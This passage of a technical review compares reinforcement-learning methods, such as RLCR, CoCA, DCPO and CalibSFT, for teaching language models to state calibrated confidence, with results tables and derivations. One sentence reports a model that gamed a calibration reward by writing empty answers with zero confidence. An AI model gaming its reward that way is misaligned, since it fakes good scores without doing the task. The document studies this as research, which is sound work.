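| Six other sets | untrained | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | RLVR | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduces accuracy. The 0.9-point gap on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about three points for each model.

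The RLVR model was not trained to state a confidence and writes nearly 100 percent every time, so the large gap in ECE measures the value of that training. The comparison doesn't test whether the end of the response is the right place for the confidence.

A harder baseline to beat is a constant forecast, which states the same confidence for every answer. On HotpotQA, always stating RLCR's own accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR does better, at 0.21, so its confidence reflects differences between answers. Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, and RLCR did not beat the constant with either. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, RLCR cut ECE from 0.38 to 0.09, but its Brier score of 0.24 only matched the constant's. With Qwen3-8B, ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and the Brier score of 0.28 was worse than the constant's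 0.24.

Some of RLCR's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones would also be available before the answer. On 500 test questions with paragraphs removed as in training, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.69 when both relevant paragraphs were present. A missing paragraph is a good reason for low confidence, and the model can detect it as soon as it has read the question.

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on the other six datasets combines underconfidence on some with overconfidence on others. On CommonsenseQA it gets 91.3 percent of answers right and has an ECE of 0.30, most of which must be underconfidence, since overconfidence can account for at most 0.09. On SimpleQA it gets 12.1 percent right and has an ECE of 0.34, most of which must be overconfidence. The model apparently learned to state middling confidence on HotpotQA and kept doing so where very high or very low confidence was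 appropriate. It clearly beats a constant forecast equal to its accuracy only on TriviaQA, with a Brier score of 0.20 against 0.24. Its ranking of answers by confidence transfers better than the confidence values themselves, with an AUROC of 0.73 on both TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, where the RLVR model scores 0.50.

### Results on mathematics, and a variant that lost accuracy

Damani and colleagues also trained the same model on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from Big-Math, a large maths dataset. The model's uncertainty analyses were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps of the solution, so the team tried a variant, SFT+RLCR, which adds a short round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For the fine-tuning, they had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, write analyses of 500 of the untrained model's solutions.

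The maths columns average over Math500, GSM8K and held-out Big-Math problems. The others average over HotpotQA and the four sets without maths problems.

| Model | Maths accuracy (%) | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Other accuracy (%) | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 56.1 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 72.9 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
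| SFT+RLCR | 72.2 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| SFT+RLCR, extra prompt line | 72.5 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 49.8 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

SFT+RLCR has the best calibration and discrimination in both domains, but outside mathematics its accuracy is seven points lower than plain RLCR's. Damani and colleagues read the model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number inside the answer tags. They had first suspected that the fine-tuning had made the model forget things. Adding one line to the prompt, warning the model not to put numbers in the answer tags when the question isn't mathematical, recovered six of the seven points.

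The same line also removed much of the variant's lead in calibration outside mathematics. That makes sense if the misplaced numbers were easy to recognise as wrong, since a model that had answered a trivia question with a stray number could then easily give that answer low confidence.

### Evidence that the number depends on the attempt

The argument for placing confidence after the answer is that the model can then judge the particular attempt it made. In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, the models were asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The RLCR model answered with an invented name, "Dr. David W. Schiedek", then wrote in its analysis that this was not a well-known figure in the field and gave a confidence of 0.25. The RLVR model named a different wrong person and gave a confidence of 100.

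A more systematic test measured how much the stated confidence varied across 16 complete responses to each question, and then across 16 samples of only the analysis and the confidence, with one solution and answer kept fixed. The confidence varied noticeably more across complete responses, so it depends on the solution and isn't just noise around a fixed judgement of the question. This doesn't show that the confidence is higher when the answer is correct.

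A voting experiment with RLCR gives indirect evidence that a model's stated confidence distinguishes right from wrong attempts at the same question. When a model answers a question several times, one can take the most common answer or weight each vote by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was more accurate on average over seven test sets. If confidence reflected only the question's difficulty, every vote on that question would have the same weight and the result wouldn't change, so the gain must come from right attempts getting higher confidence than wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the confidences were also roughly consistent with each other. When the model gave several different answers to one question, their confidences added up to about 1, as they should if only one answer can be right. On unfamiliar test sets, the sums were often above 1.

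### Which tokens the reward reaches

RLCR applies one reward to the whole response. Suppose the model had written the same confidence numbers after its answers in the five rollouts from the CoCA example. Each advantage would then be the reward minus the group average of 0.34, because Damani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Confidence | Answer | Reward | Advantage, all tokens |
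|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | 0.99 | +0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | wrong | −0.36 | −0.70 |
| C | 0.8 | right | 0.96 | +0.62 |
| D | 0.9 | wrong | −0.81 | −1.15 |
| E | 0.7 | right | 0.91 | +0.57 |

CoCA discourages the 0.9 confidence equally in A and D. RLCR encourages it in A and discourages it in D, which is what we want when the model states its confidence after its answer.

The shared reward can discourage a good confidence estimate when the answer is wrong. If B's confidence had been 0.1, an excellent forecast for a wrong answer, its reward would have been −0.01. This is still below the group average, so the update would have made the 0.1 less likely along with the rest of the response. Over many similar responses the effect cancels out, because higher confidences on wrong answers get even lower rewards. Until then, it adds noise as an overconfident model learns to give low confidence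 to wrong answers.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoid this by training the confidence separately, using the method called ReDoubt in the previous section. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the model is given the question and a finished answer, and chooses only the confidence tokens. The reward is based on the logarithmic score, clipped to keep it finite. Since the answer is already written, the model can't raise its reward by writing a worse one.

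Damani and colleagues tested the same idea with a squared reward, starting from their finished RLVR model. When the calibration reward covered the whole response, the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When it covered only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent on HotpotQA and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that RLVR may leave a model with too little variety in its outputs to be a good starting point, or that learning accuracy and calibration together helps both.

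Wang and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with several methods and tested each on eight sets of maths problems and eight of general questions. On maths, ReDoubt's AUROC was 81.1 percent and RLCR's was 82.4. On the general questions, ReDoubt had the lower ECE, 24.0 percent against RLCR's 31.2. Training the confidence separately can evidently work, at least with some starting models.

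### Mixing the group target and the instance target

DCPO, the method from Ma and colleagues that rewards reasoning and confidence separately, reduces the noise in the instance target by combining it with the group target.

We can calculate the effect of such a mixture in the earlier example, where a model solves each question 60 percent of the time and its answers look either strong, with a 0.9 chance of being right, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. The group has 16 rollouts, and the hybrid gives the two targets equal weight.

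| Target | Average for strong answers | Average for weak answers | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Hybrid | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Group | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.015 |

The hybrid removes about 70 percent of the variance but pulls every value about halfway to the question's average. A model that learned it perfectly would still rank its answers correctly, but its ECE would be 0.14 and its Brier score would be 0.17, when 0.15 is possible. More rollouts don't remove this bias. The hybrid therefore helps if noise is the main obstacle to learning, but hurts if the model could have learned the instance target anyway.

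COREA, which also states its confidence after the answer, uses only the group target, so the bottom row applies to it. ORCE optimises the answer and the confidence separately, as *Rewarding Doubt* does.

The experiments on DCPO don't settle whether the separation and the mixture are worthwhile. On five maths benchmarks, Ma and colleagues found that DCPO beat RLCR in accuracy by 4.3 percent. They take this to confirm their proof that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. But Damani and colleagues saw no real loss of accuracy from RLCR, and neither did Wang and colleagues. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, RLCR solved 65.3 percent of the maths problems, RLVR 64.2 percent and DCPO 64.7 percent. DCPO had a lower ECE on maths than RLCR (12.2 percent against 14.5) but also a lower AUROC (78.2 against 82.4), which is roughly what one would expect from a target that shrinks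 the differences between answers.

### Why a few high values dominate

Wang and colleagues prove that training has little effect on confidence values the model rarely writes. At the start of training, these are the low values.

For a fixed answer, suppose the model chooses its confidence from a list of values q₁, q₂ and so on, with probabilities πᵢ. The softmax function computes these probabilities from scores ηᵢ, called logits, which training adjusts. Let uᵢ = −E[(qᵢ − c)²] be the expected reward for stating qᵢ, and let J = Σᵢ πᵢuᵢ be the average reward. We can omit RLCR's correctness term because it adds the same amount to every uᵢ and so doesn't affect how training adjusts the logits.

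Raising ηᵢ slightly increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and reduces every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. The effect on the average reward is therefore

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ πᵢπⱼuⱼ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

The rewards all lie between −1 and 0, so uᵢ − J is at most 1 in absolute value, and the size of the push on a value is at most πᵢ. If one value has probability 1 − ε, J is within ε of that value's reward, so the push on it is at most ε. The other values' probabilities sum to ε, so the pushes on them add up to at most ε, which makes the total at most 2ε.

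For example, suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model writes a confidence of 0.95 for it 98 percent of the time and 0.3 the other 2 percent. The expected reward is −0.63 for writing 0.95 and −0.21 for writing 0.3. Despite this large difference, the push towards 0.3 is only 0.008. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be 0.106, about thirteen times as strong.

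Slow learning also worsens the Brier score. If the model never writes a confidence below 0.7 for this answer, which has a 0.3 chance of being correct, its expected score is at least (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16 above the unavoidable 0.21.

The bound describes an idealised model, and in a real one the concentration slows learning but doesn't prevent it. A real model shares its weights across questions, so what it learns from one low number can carry over to others. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the updates in groups whose rewards are nearly equal.

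In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the three most common values still made up 68 percent of the confidences on the maths sets after RLCR training. Accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath, a set of university-level science and maths problems, than on Math500, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

They also report that AUROC fell during training with RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, from 71–74 percent to 64–68 percent, and conclude that the models lowered their confidence without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their test results don't support such a strong conclusion, because RLCR's AUROC on the maths sets was 82.4 percent, up from 71.9 before training. The training procedure discards questions on which all rollouts are right or all are wrong. If the training curves cover only the remaining questions, where difficulty varies less, that may explain why they disagree with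 the test results.

By contrast, the RLCR model that Damani and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B used the full range of confidences on HotpotQA, with many between 0.4 and 0.8. They started from a model without instruction tuning, and two thirds of their training questions lacked a relevant paragraph, so low confidence often earned a reward. Their weaker results with Qwen3-8B, the model that Wang and colleagues studied, fit the idea that the starting distribution matters.

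### CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised training, which they call CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. For its examples, they sampled 50 responses to each of about 37,000 maths questions and replaced the confidence in each response with a hybrid target, the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question with a 60 percent success rate, right responses get 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. The equal weighting gives every right response at least 0.5 and every wrong one less than 0.5, whatever the question.

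Most questions were always solved or never solved, so 61 percent of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. To balance the targets, Wang and colleagues drew 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The model learned to state its confidence from all the examples, but learned the reasoning and the answer only from those with correct answers, so that it wouldn't imitate its own mistakes.

The table gives results for five methods on Qwen3-8B, in percent, first without CalibSFT and then with it. Only C3RL has the model write a whole number from 0 to 9.

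| Method | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14.46 → 8.59 | 82.36 → 86.32 | 31.17 → 18.20 | 69.38 → 71.31 |
| ReDoubt | 16.94 → 14.28 | 81.05 → 86.99 | 23.98 → 18.89 | 69.88 → 73.93 |
| CoCA | 19.95 → 18.51 | 80.66 → 85.63 | 24.12 → 18.89 | 66.79 → 71.22 |
| DCPO | 12.16 → 10.39 | 78.21 → 85.08 | 32.41 → 17.31 | 68.13 → 72.75 |
| C3RL | 28.06 → 14.35 | 68.36 → 79.70 | 48.00 → 17.38 | 62.19 → 63.03 |

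Average accuracy also rises by one or two points for most of the methods. Repeating the RLCR runs with three random seeds changed the maths AUROC by less than half a point, so seed variation does not explain the four-point gain. CalibSFT also lowered RLCR's average ECE over six test sets from 23.4 to 12.5 percent on a small Gemma model from Google.

The supervised stage, CalibSFT, doesn't produce good calibration by itself. After it, the model answered 94.6 percent of GSM8K questions correctly but had an ECE of 30.6 percent, nearly all of it from underconfidence. This is expected because the balanced training targets show the model as many low numbers as high ones. Once the model was writing a variety of numbers, reinforcement learning could correct the scale, and RLCR training from that starting point brought the ECE on GSM8K down to 2.8 percent.

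It is less certain that variety produced the gain. CalibSFT also teaches the model which responses deserve high or low confidence, and that could help even if the range of confidences didn't widen. Wang and colleagues compared balanced with unbalanced examples, and the unbalanced version had a slightly better AUROC (81.7 against 79.9 percent) even though three quarters of its confidences were at the extremes. But they compared the two versions only at the supervised stage. Separating the two explanations would require running reinforcement learning from each version.

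CalibSFT also needs substantial compute: sampling the 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for a 200-step RLCR run. The same data can be reused for every method that starts from the same model, though, and sampling ten responses per question takes only about 32 GPU-hours.

The CoCA row apparently tests confidence written after the answer, not before it. Wang and colleagues trained CoCA in their default format, whose prompt asks for the reasoning, then the answer and then the confidence. They therefore applied CoCA's group target and segmented rewards to a number at the end of the response.

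This row therefore tests the group target where Finlay and colleagues argue it doesn't belong. It did poorly on maths calibration, with the highest ECE of the four methods that state a probability. This may be partly because the training questions were filtered to exclude those where all eight rollouts were right. The group target can therefore never exceed 7/8, and CoCA loses the groups that would teach it to state a confidence near 1. On GSM8K the model was right 94.7 percent of the time and had an ECE of 21.1 percent, so its stated confidence was far too low on easy problems.

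## Whether reasoning about confidence improves it

In an RLCR response, the model reasons its way to an answer, analyzes its uncertainty, and then states its confidence. The reasoning may turn up a rival answer and the analysis may point to a weak step, either of which could help the model judge its answer. It is also possible that neither helps much until training has taught the model to turn such signs into a number. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

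### RLCR with and without its analysis

Damani and colleagues tested the analysis and the reward together. They ran both the RLCR model they had trained on HotpotQA and the RLVR model with their usual prompts, and then with a prompt that told them to state their confidence straight after the answer.

| Test | Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
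| | RLCR, no analysis | 61.7 | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| | RLVR, with analysis | 62.3 | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| | RLVR | 63.0 | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2 | 300 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | RLCR, no analysis | 56.5 | 179 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| | RLVR, with analysis | 52.6 | 221 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| | RLVR | 53.9 | 142 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The reward lowers ECE far more than the analysis does. On HotpotQA, the reward lowers it by about 0.3 whether or not the model writes an analysis, while the analysis lowers it by 0.06 for the RLCR model and 0.03 for the RLVR model. On the other six datasets, the reward lowers ECE by about 0.2 and the analysis by 0.05 to 0.07. Dropping the analysis also shortens the RLCR model's output on HotpotQA by more than half, with almost no loss of accuracy.

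ECE may understate how much the analysis helps, though. Without the analysis, RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA is 0.23, barely better than the 0.236 of a constant forecast, so most of RLCR's advantage over the constant forecast on that test depends on the analysis.

This comparison could overstate or understate how much the analysis helps. Damani and colleagues removed the analysis only at test time, from a model that had written one in every training response. The model had never practised going straight from an answer to a number, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar format. But writing analyses during training may also have taught it to sense its own errors, even without writing an analysis at test time. Separating these effects would require a model trained without the analysis from the start. The RLCR runs by Wang and colleagues come close to this, since their default format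 apparently has no analysis, but they didn't train a version with one for comparison.

The RLVR half of the table doesn't isolate the effect of analysis either, because the way of asking for the number also changed. The plain RLVR model only completes an appended sentence with its number, while the version with analysis gets RLCR's long prompt, with instructions to list specific uncertainties, mention approaches that might lead to other answers, and avoid suggesting fixes. Even so, the version with analysis had an ECE of 0.34, so a detailed prompt did little for a model with no training in stating confidence.

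### What an analysis can add

A model writes its analysis from the question, its reasoning and its answer, so in principle the analysis adds no new evidence about whether the answer is correct. An ideal judge would gain nothing from it, but a weaker judge might, because the analysis spells out what the judge would otherwise have to work out.

Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, and found some evidence that reasoning about confidence improves it. One classifier read the RLVR model's responses, which contain no analysis of uncertainty. The other read the RLCR model's responses, including the analysis but with the confidence numbers deleted. At 7 billion parameters the two did about equally well. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion, the classifier that read the analyses had lower ECE and Brier scores. Apparently, the smaller classifiers needed the analysis to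 detect likely errors that the larger one could detect from the solution alone.

However, the two classifiers read responses from different models, so the solutions differed as well as the analyses. If RLCR training also makes the reasoning more openly doubtful, that alone could help a small classifier. A fairer test would train both classifiers on RLCR's responses, with the analysis removed from one set. The analyses may also have been unusually helpful on this data, because many questions lacked a relevant paragraph, and an analysis that points this out gives a small classifier an easy clue.

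The content of the analysis probably matters too. SFT+RLCR, the variant fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's analyses, separated right maths answers from wrong ones better than plain RLCR did. For those analyses, DeepSeek-R1 was prompted to check each step of the solution in order, writing as if the solution were its own. The prompt didn't include a request for a confidence, so the model learned how to check a solution from the fine-tuning and how to state a confidence from the reinforcement learning. Both models had the same reward, so this is the best sign in the paper that a good analysis helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones. A 7-billion-parameter model may not discover such checking by itself.

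Writing several analyses of the same answer helps much less. Damani and colleagues kept the answer fixed, sampled K analyses, each ending in a confidence, and averaged the numbers. The Brier score improved as K grew, but only modestly. Some algebra explains why. If the confidences for one answer have mean m and variance v, the expected squared error of an average over K of them is

(m − c)² + v/K

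where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging shrinks only the second term. If the confidences had a standard deviation of 0.1, v would be 0.01, and even an unlimited number of analyses would improve the score by no more than 0.01. The RLCR model's confidences for a fixed answer mostly varied little, so there was little to gain. An error that all the analyses share stays in the first term.

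### Models that reconsider their answers

The evidence that reasoning about the problem itself improves stated confidence comes largely from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, by Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025). They compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. They tested the models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and four sets of multiple-choice questions that require more reasoning. Every model received the same instructions, which were to reason step by step to an answer, reason about how confident to be, and choose one of ten confidence levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

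The ordinary models also reasoned step by step, so the comparison is between two styles of reasoning. The reasoning models used slow thinking, the paper's term for trying alternatives, checking work and backtracking. In 33 of 36 pairings of model and test, they did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, at nearly the same accuracy. Better calibration wasn't just a side effect of better answers, since GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than its ordinary counterpart on NonambigQA even though it answered seven percentage points fewer questions correctly.

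In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC because its confidence depended on whether its worked-out answer was among the options. When it was, the model usually stated 95 percent confidence. When it wasn't, the model picked the closest option and stated 85 percent. Both numbers were overconfident, but they ranked the answers fairly well.

Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures in the tables for every measure on every test, so one set is probably a copying error. This somewhat weakens the evidence. Qwen3 would otherwise offer the cleanest comparison in the study, because its slow thinking can be switched on and off.

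Although better calibrated, the reasoning models were still poorly calibrated. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the six models' Brier scores ranged from 0.275 to 0.385. Each would have scored better by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, since that never gives a Brier score worse than 0.25.

To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues then cut each trace off at successive tenths of its length and asked for the answer and confidence at that point. Calibration and discrimination generally improved steadily along the trace for the reasoning models, but for the ordinary models they mostly showed no clear trend and sometimes declined. In one trace, the answer was always Cleisthenes, the Athenian statesman, but the confidence rose when the model recalled that he had created the council of 500, fell when it considered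 Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

They also edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model state its confidence after reading the edited version. GPT-4.1 rewrote the traces for the third and fourth rows of this table.

| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
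| No hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the explicit reasoning about confidence had little effect, which agrees with the small effect of the analysis in the RLCR experiment. Removing the alternatives and the backtracking harmed calibration most, and ECE was then about the same as with no reasoning trace. This is expected, because GPT-4.1 kept only the passages that supported the final answer, so the model read a one-sided case for it. The stated confidence evidently depends on the alternative answers a model has considered. The hedges seem to affect the scale of the stated confidence more than how it ranks answers. Without them, the model gave almost only 95 or 65 percent on TriviaQA, which was overconfident but separated right answers from wrong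 ones better than before.

Non-reasoning models can learn slow thinking from examples in the prompt. When Yoon and colleagues gave GLM-4 three of R1-Distill's slow-thinking traces, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The two other models they tried improved less, with ECE falling from 0.135 to 0.091 and from 0.118 to 0.096.

None of these models had training aimed at confidence, so such training isn't necessary for a useful confidence estimate. The RLVR model that Damani and colleagues tested may have written too little reasoning to base an estimate on. It averaged 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, which leaves little room for considering and rejecting alternatives. It was also less than a quarter of the other models' size, and Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with scale.

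### When more reasoning makes overconfidence worse

*Reasoning about Uncertainty*, a 2025 Princeton paper by Mei, Zhang and colleagues, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions.

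The detailed results are more mixed than that conclusion. Averaged over all the tests, deeper reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percent and lowered ECE by 5.5 percent. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, little changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose by much more.

More reasoning raised the models' confidence on GPQA too, but accuracy rose by more, so ECE still fell. For a model that is overconfident at every level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. If the reported changes are percentage points, the 10.8-point gain in accuracy would have lowered ECE by the same amount had confidence stayed the same. ECE fell by only 5.5 points, so confidence must have risen by about five.

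Mei and colleagues also separately analyzed the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence, so any general rise in confidence counts as worse calibration, even if the rise was justified on questions the model got right. The result therefore doesn't show whether deeper reasoning made the stated confidence less informative. That would require comparing the rise on wrong answers with the rise on right ones. AUROC does that, but Mei and colleagues measured only calibration error.

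Much of the disagreement between the two papers arises because they compare different amounts of thinking. Yoon and colleagues compare slow thinking with little or none of it, while Mei and colleagues compare a lot of it with even more. Where the studies overlap, they agree fairly well. When Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue by adding the word "Wait" at the end of the trace, calibration didn't reliably improve. They suggest that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity.

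The tasks may explain some of the remaining difference, though this is untested. On TriviaQA, the 32-billion-parameter models answer about 70 to 80 percent of the questions correctly, so they often know the plausible alternatives to an answer and can compare them. SimpleQA's questions cover more obscure facts. A model that never learned a fact can't recover it by reasoning, and a longer trace may only elaborate on a guess. In both studies, calibration was worse on the tests where accuracy was lower. The ECE of R1-Distill, for example, was nearly five times as high on NonambigQA as on TriviaQA.

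The models differ as well. On questions they always got wrong, o3-mini's confidence rose more than three times as much as Claude's, so two systems can't represent reasoning models in general, let alone those released since. Differences in prompts probably explain less. Mei and colleagues tried four prompts and found little difference in accuracy or calibration. In one they asked for a confidence at each step, and in another for the five best guesses. But none of the four matches the procedure of Yoon and colleagues, who asked models to reason about their confidence in a separate stage and forced three of them to do so.

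### Asking for flaws

Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model can correct its confidence by examining its own reasoning. They gave the trace and answer to a fresh instance of the model, which left the answer unchanged and stated a new confidence in it. In one version, they used a neutral prompt to ask the model to reason about its uncertainty. In a second, more critical version, they asked it to find flaws. The third version was the same as the second, except that they didn't show the model the original confidence.

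The neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse on average across three models and three difficult tests, while the two critical prompts improved it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, most of all on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse calibrated, and the share of its confidences between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues offer no explanation beyond unknown details of a closed model. Claude was the best calibrated of the models to begin with, so it had less overconfidence to remove, but that doesn't explain why it became more confident.

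The improvement doesn't prove that the models found real flaws, because a prompt that demands flaws could lower confidence in every answer, and that alone reduces ECE when a model is overconfident. On StrategyQA, the easiest of the three tests, the version that hid the original confidence slightly raised average ECE, as lowering confidence in every answer would do where most answers are right. If the models had found real flaws, confidence should have fallen more on wrong answers than on right ones, but again the published measures don't test this.

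### How training changes confidence along the trace

The effect of reasoning may also depend on how a model learned to reason. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths: the released model and three versions trained further, all on the same problems. The first was trained to imitate a larger teacher model's correct solutions. The second was trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the teacher guides each token.

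Their measure isn't a stated number. It records how sharply the model's probabilities for the next token concentrate on a few choices, so it can follow confidence all the way through a response, including at moments when the model writes nothing about it. They tested it at three points:

| Model | Before reasoning: AUROC for solving the problem | After reasoning: accuracy of majority vote (%) | Accuracy when only the most confident 10% vote (%) |
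|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

Before reasoning, the distilled model's signal best predicted which problems it would solve. After reasoning, only the RLVR model's signal clearly helped pick out good solutions. When a drop in confidence during reasoning triggered an early stop, the imitation model showed the clearest gains on the hardest problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8 to 26.9 percent when the procedure kept only 30 percent of the tokens.

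Li, Du and colleagues found that the RLVR model's confidence signal became useful only after the model had committed to an approach. The distilled model's signal was useful early on but got worse with further reasoning and could reverse, with wrong solutions showing higher confidence than right ones.

The RLVR model's AUROC of 0.320 is well below 0.5, which means that the signal ranks problems backwards. A signal that does this reliably is still informative. On Math500 the AUROC is 0.255, so reversing the ranking would give 0.745, slightly above the distilled model's 0.734. Since the measure before reasoning comes from a single token, it may partly reflect how the model usually opens a solution. A stated confidence could behave quite differently, and these results don't contradict the steady improvement that Yoon and colleagues found.

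### Rewarding confidence in the reasoning

If a model's working contains signs of error, a reward might teach it to notice them. RL-ARC, a method that Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, built on RLCR, asks the model for two numbers: a confidence r that its reasoning is sound and a confidence q that its answer is right. The reward is RLCR's, minus a penalty:

- λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong

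The penalty on right answers keeps the two numbers close together, and the penalty on wrong answers discourages confidence in the reasoning that produced them, though no one checks whether the reasoning is sound.

On maths, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.13 with RL-ARC, compared with 0.76 and 0.17 with RLCR. On six unfamiliar test sets, its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17. Qwen2.5-7B gained less. Its ECE on the unfamiliar sets fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but its AUROC stayed at 0.54, and its Brier score of 0.26 is no better than constant forecasts would achieve.

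Some of the improvement in ECE may come from a built-in push towards lower numbers. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and both weights equal λ. Setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives

r = pq and q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

With p = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the best answer confidence is about 0.54. The reward is therefore no longer proper, and a model that fully maximizes it will understate its confidence. This is often an improvement for a model that is overconfident on new kinds of question.

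Lee and Lee switched the two penalties on and off for Qwen2.5-7B and measured the effect on the unfamiliar sets:

| Penalty on right answers | Penalty on wrong answers | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 46.0 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| yes | no | 47.5 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| no | yes | 47.1 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| yes | yes | 47.3 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The whole gain in ECE comes from the penalty on wrong answers. When used alone, that penalty doesn't involve q, and the best policy is to write r = 0 every time and state the same answer confidence as under RLCR. The lower ECE must therefore come from the way the model learns, perhaps because training it to write a low number for its reasoning also lowers the number it writes for its answer. AUROC hardly changes in any version, so for this model the reasoning confidence seems mainly to reduce overconfidence. The larger AUROC gain of Qwen3-8B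 may have another cause, but the published ablation covers only the older model.

Lee and Lee also tested Behavioral Calibration, which combines the confidences a model states throughout its reasoning. It had higher ECE and lower AUROC than RLCR with both models, on maths and on the unfamiliar sets, so collecting more confidences from the trace doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

### Confidence training that changes the reasoning

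Training a model to state its confidence can also change how it reasons. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned two small models on the primary-school problems of GSM8K. They used the group target over ten sampled responses as the confidence label. The training loss covered only the confidence tokens, which come after the answer, so it did not directly train the reasoning.

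The reasoning changed anyway. About 20 percent of Llama-3.2-3B's responses contained a self-check, such as a statement that it would recalculate, up from under 1.5 percent. Its average response on GSM8K grew from 227 to 289 tokens, and its lowest-confidence responses were nearly five times as long as the original model's average. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06. On Math500, which wasn't in the training data, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.18 and accuracy rose from 41.2 to 56.6 percent. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on Math500 rose only 1.4 points and AUROC barely changed, so these effects depend heavily on the model.

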